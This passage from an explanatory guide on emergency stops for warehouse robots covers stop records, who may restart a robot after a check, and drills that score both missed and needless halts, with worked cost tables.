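- what the operator saw and why they pressed the button, in their own words

The law guarantees only part of this. The Machinery Regulation requires certain learning machines to record the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. Machines must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. But these records exist only to show a national authority that the machine meets the rules. A warehouse that wants the video or the planned path should require them in its contract with the supplier.

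An incomplete report can do further harm, because regulators and other companies cannot learn from a stop, or a failure to stop, that they don't know about. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged the woman, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The investigator should look for the cause by testing it. If the robot reported a wet floor, someone can check the floor, photograph it from the robot's position and replay the sensor data with the glare removed. The result then determines who may restart the robot. A warehouse could adopt a rule like this one:

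| What the check finds | Who may restart the robot | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The action was right | The operator | The spill is gone and the aisle is clear |
| The action was wrong and the cause is known | A technician | The repair works in an empty aisle |
| Nobody can find the cause | A named safety manager | Low speed, away from people, with extra recording |
| The robot touched someone, or a safety function failed | Someone who does not answer for the day's deliveries | A completed investigation |

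Most halts should fall into the first two rows and take minutes. If every press of the button led to a full investigation, C, the loss from a needless halt, would rise and operators would hesitate to press it. The stricter rows separate the power to stop the robot from the power to restart it, as the offshore drilling rule does.

The warehouse should settle these matters beforehand. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams define approved exit states, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its permission to work. Teams should also check what the robot does when the stop ends, because the palletizer that crushed a worker had restarted by itself. The Machinery Regulation generally requires a deliberate action to restart a machine, but it lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

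### Drills that score both errors

An ordinary emergency drill tests whether people press the stop button when something goes wrong, so an operator who pressed it at every surprise would get a perfect score. A better drill also includes robot actions that look wrong but are correct, and counts unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

| What the robot does in the drill | What is really there | Correct response |
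|---|---|---|
| Puts the box down and backs away slowly | A puddle | Let it continue |
| Puts the box down and backs away slowly | Glare on dry concrete | Halt or correct it |
| Stands still for 20 seconds | A person around the corner | Let it continue |
| Carries a box smoothly along its usual route | The wrong label on the box | Halt or correct it |
| Backs away from a puddle | A dummy close behind it | Halt it immediately |

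The last drill teaches operators that they may need to stop a robot even when there is a good reason for its action. The drill with the wrong box tests whether they notice a mistake when the robot's behavior looks familiar.

Suppose two operators each complete 20 drills in which the robot should be halted and 20 in which it should not. The cautious operator halts it in 18 of the first kind and 14 of the second. The patient operator halts it in 15 of the first kind and 3 of the second. The patient operator is much better at telling the two kinds apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7 against 0.8, but misses five necessary halts while the cautious operator misses two.

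The next table gives the average cost, in dollars, of an unfamiliar action. It uses the invented costs from the earlier halting rule and assumes that 14% of unfamiliar actions are wrong. The middle column raises the cost of a needless halt to about $1,700, to allow for people who learn to ignore alarms.

| | Warehouse robot | Warehouse robot, with ignored alarms | Two-legged robot on a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
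| Halting every time | 312 | 1,602 | 8,140 |
| Cautious operator | 526 | 1,429 | 6,230 |
| Patient operator | 831 | 1,024 | 2,677 |
| Never halting | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

The cautious operator does better with the warehouse robot when each halt causes only its direct delay, and the patient operator does better in the other two columns. On the ramp, even the patient operator does barely better than one who never halts the robot. A single pass mark for every robot would therefore be a mistake. The company should first decide how much harm each error does on a particular machine, and should treat any drill with a person in danger separately, as one the operator must not miss.

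A small number of drills proves little, because an operator who misses none of 20 wrong actions could still miss up to about 14% in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Drills in which half the actions are wrong also teach operators to expect trouble. This section assumes that 14% of strange actions are wrong, so the drills should include six strange but correct actions for each wrong one, or 140 drills for 20 wrong actions. Most could use recorded video, with results pooled across operators, but some should use the real robot and the real button in a closed aisle, because video can't show how long the operator takes to reach the button or how far the robot then travels.

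The real drills can also test the organisation. An evaluator can time how long it takes to save the record and see whether anyone restarts the robot without permission. They can also note what a shift manager, unaware of the drill, says to an operator who has just halted a robot for no good reason.
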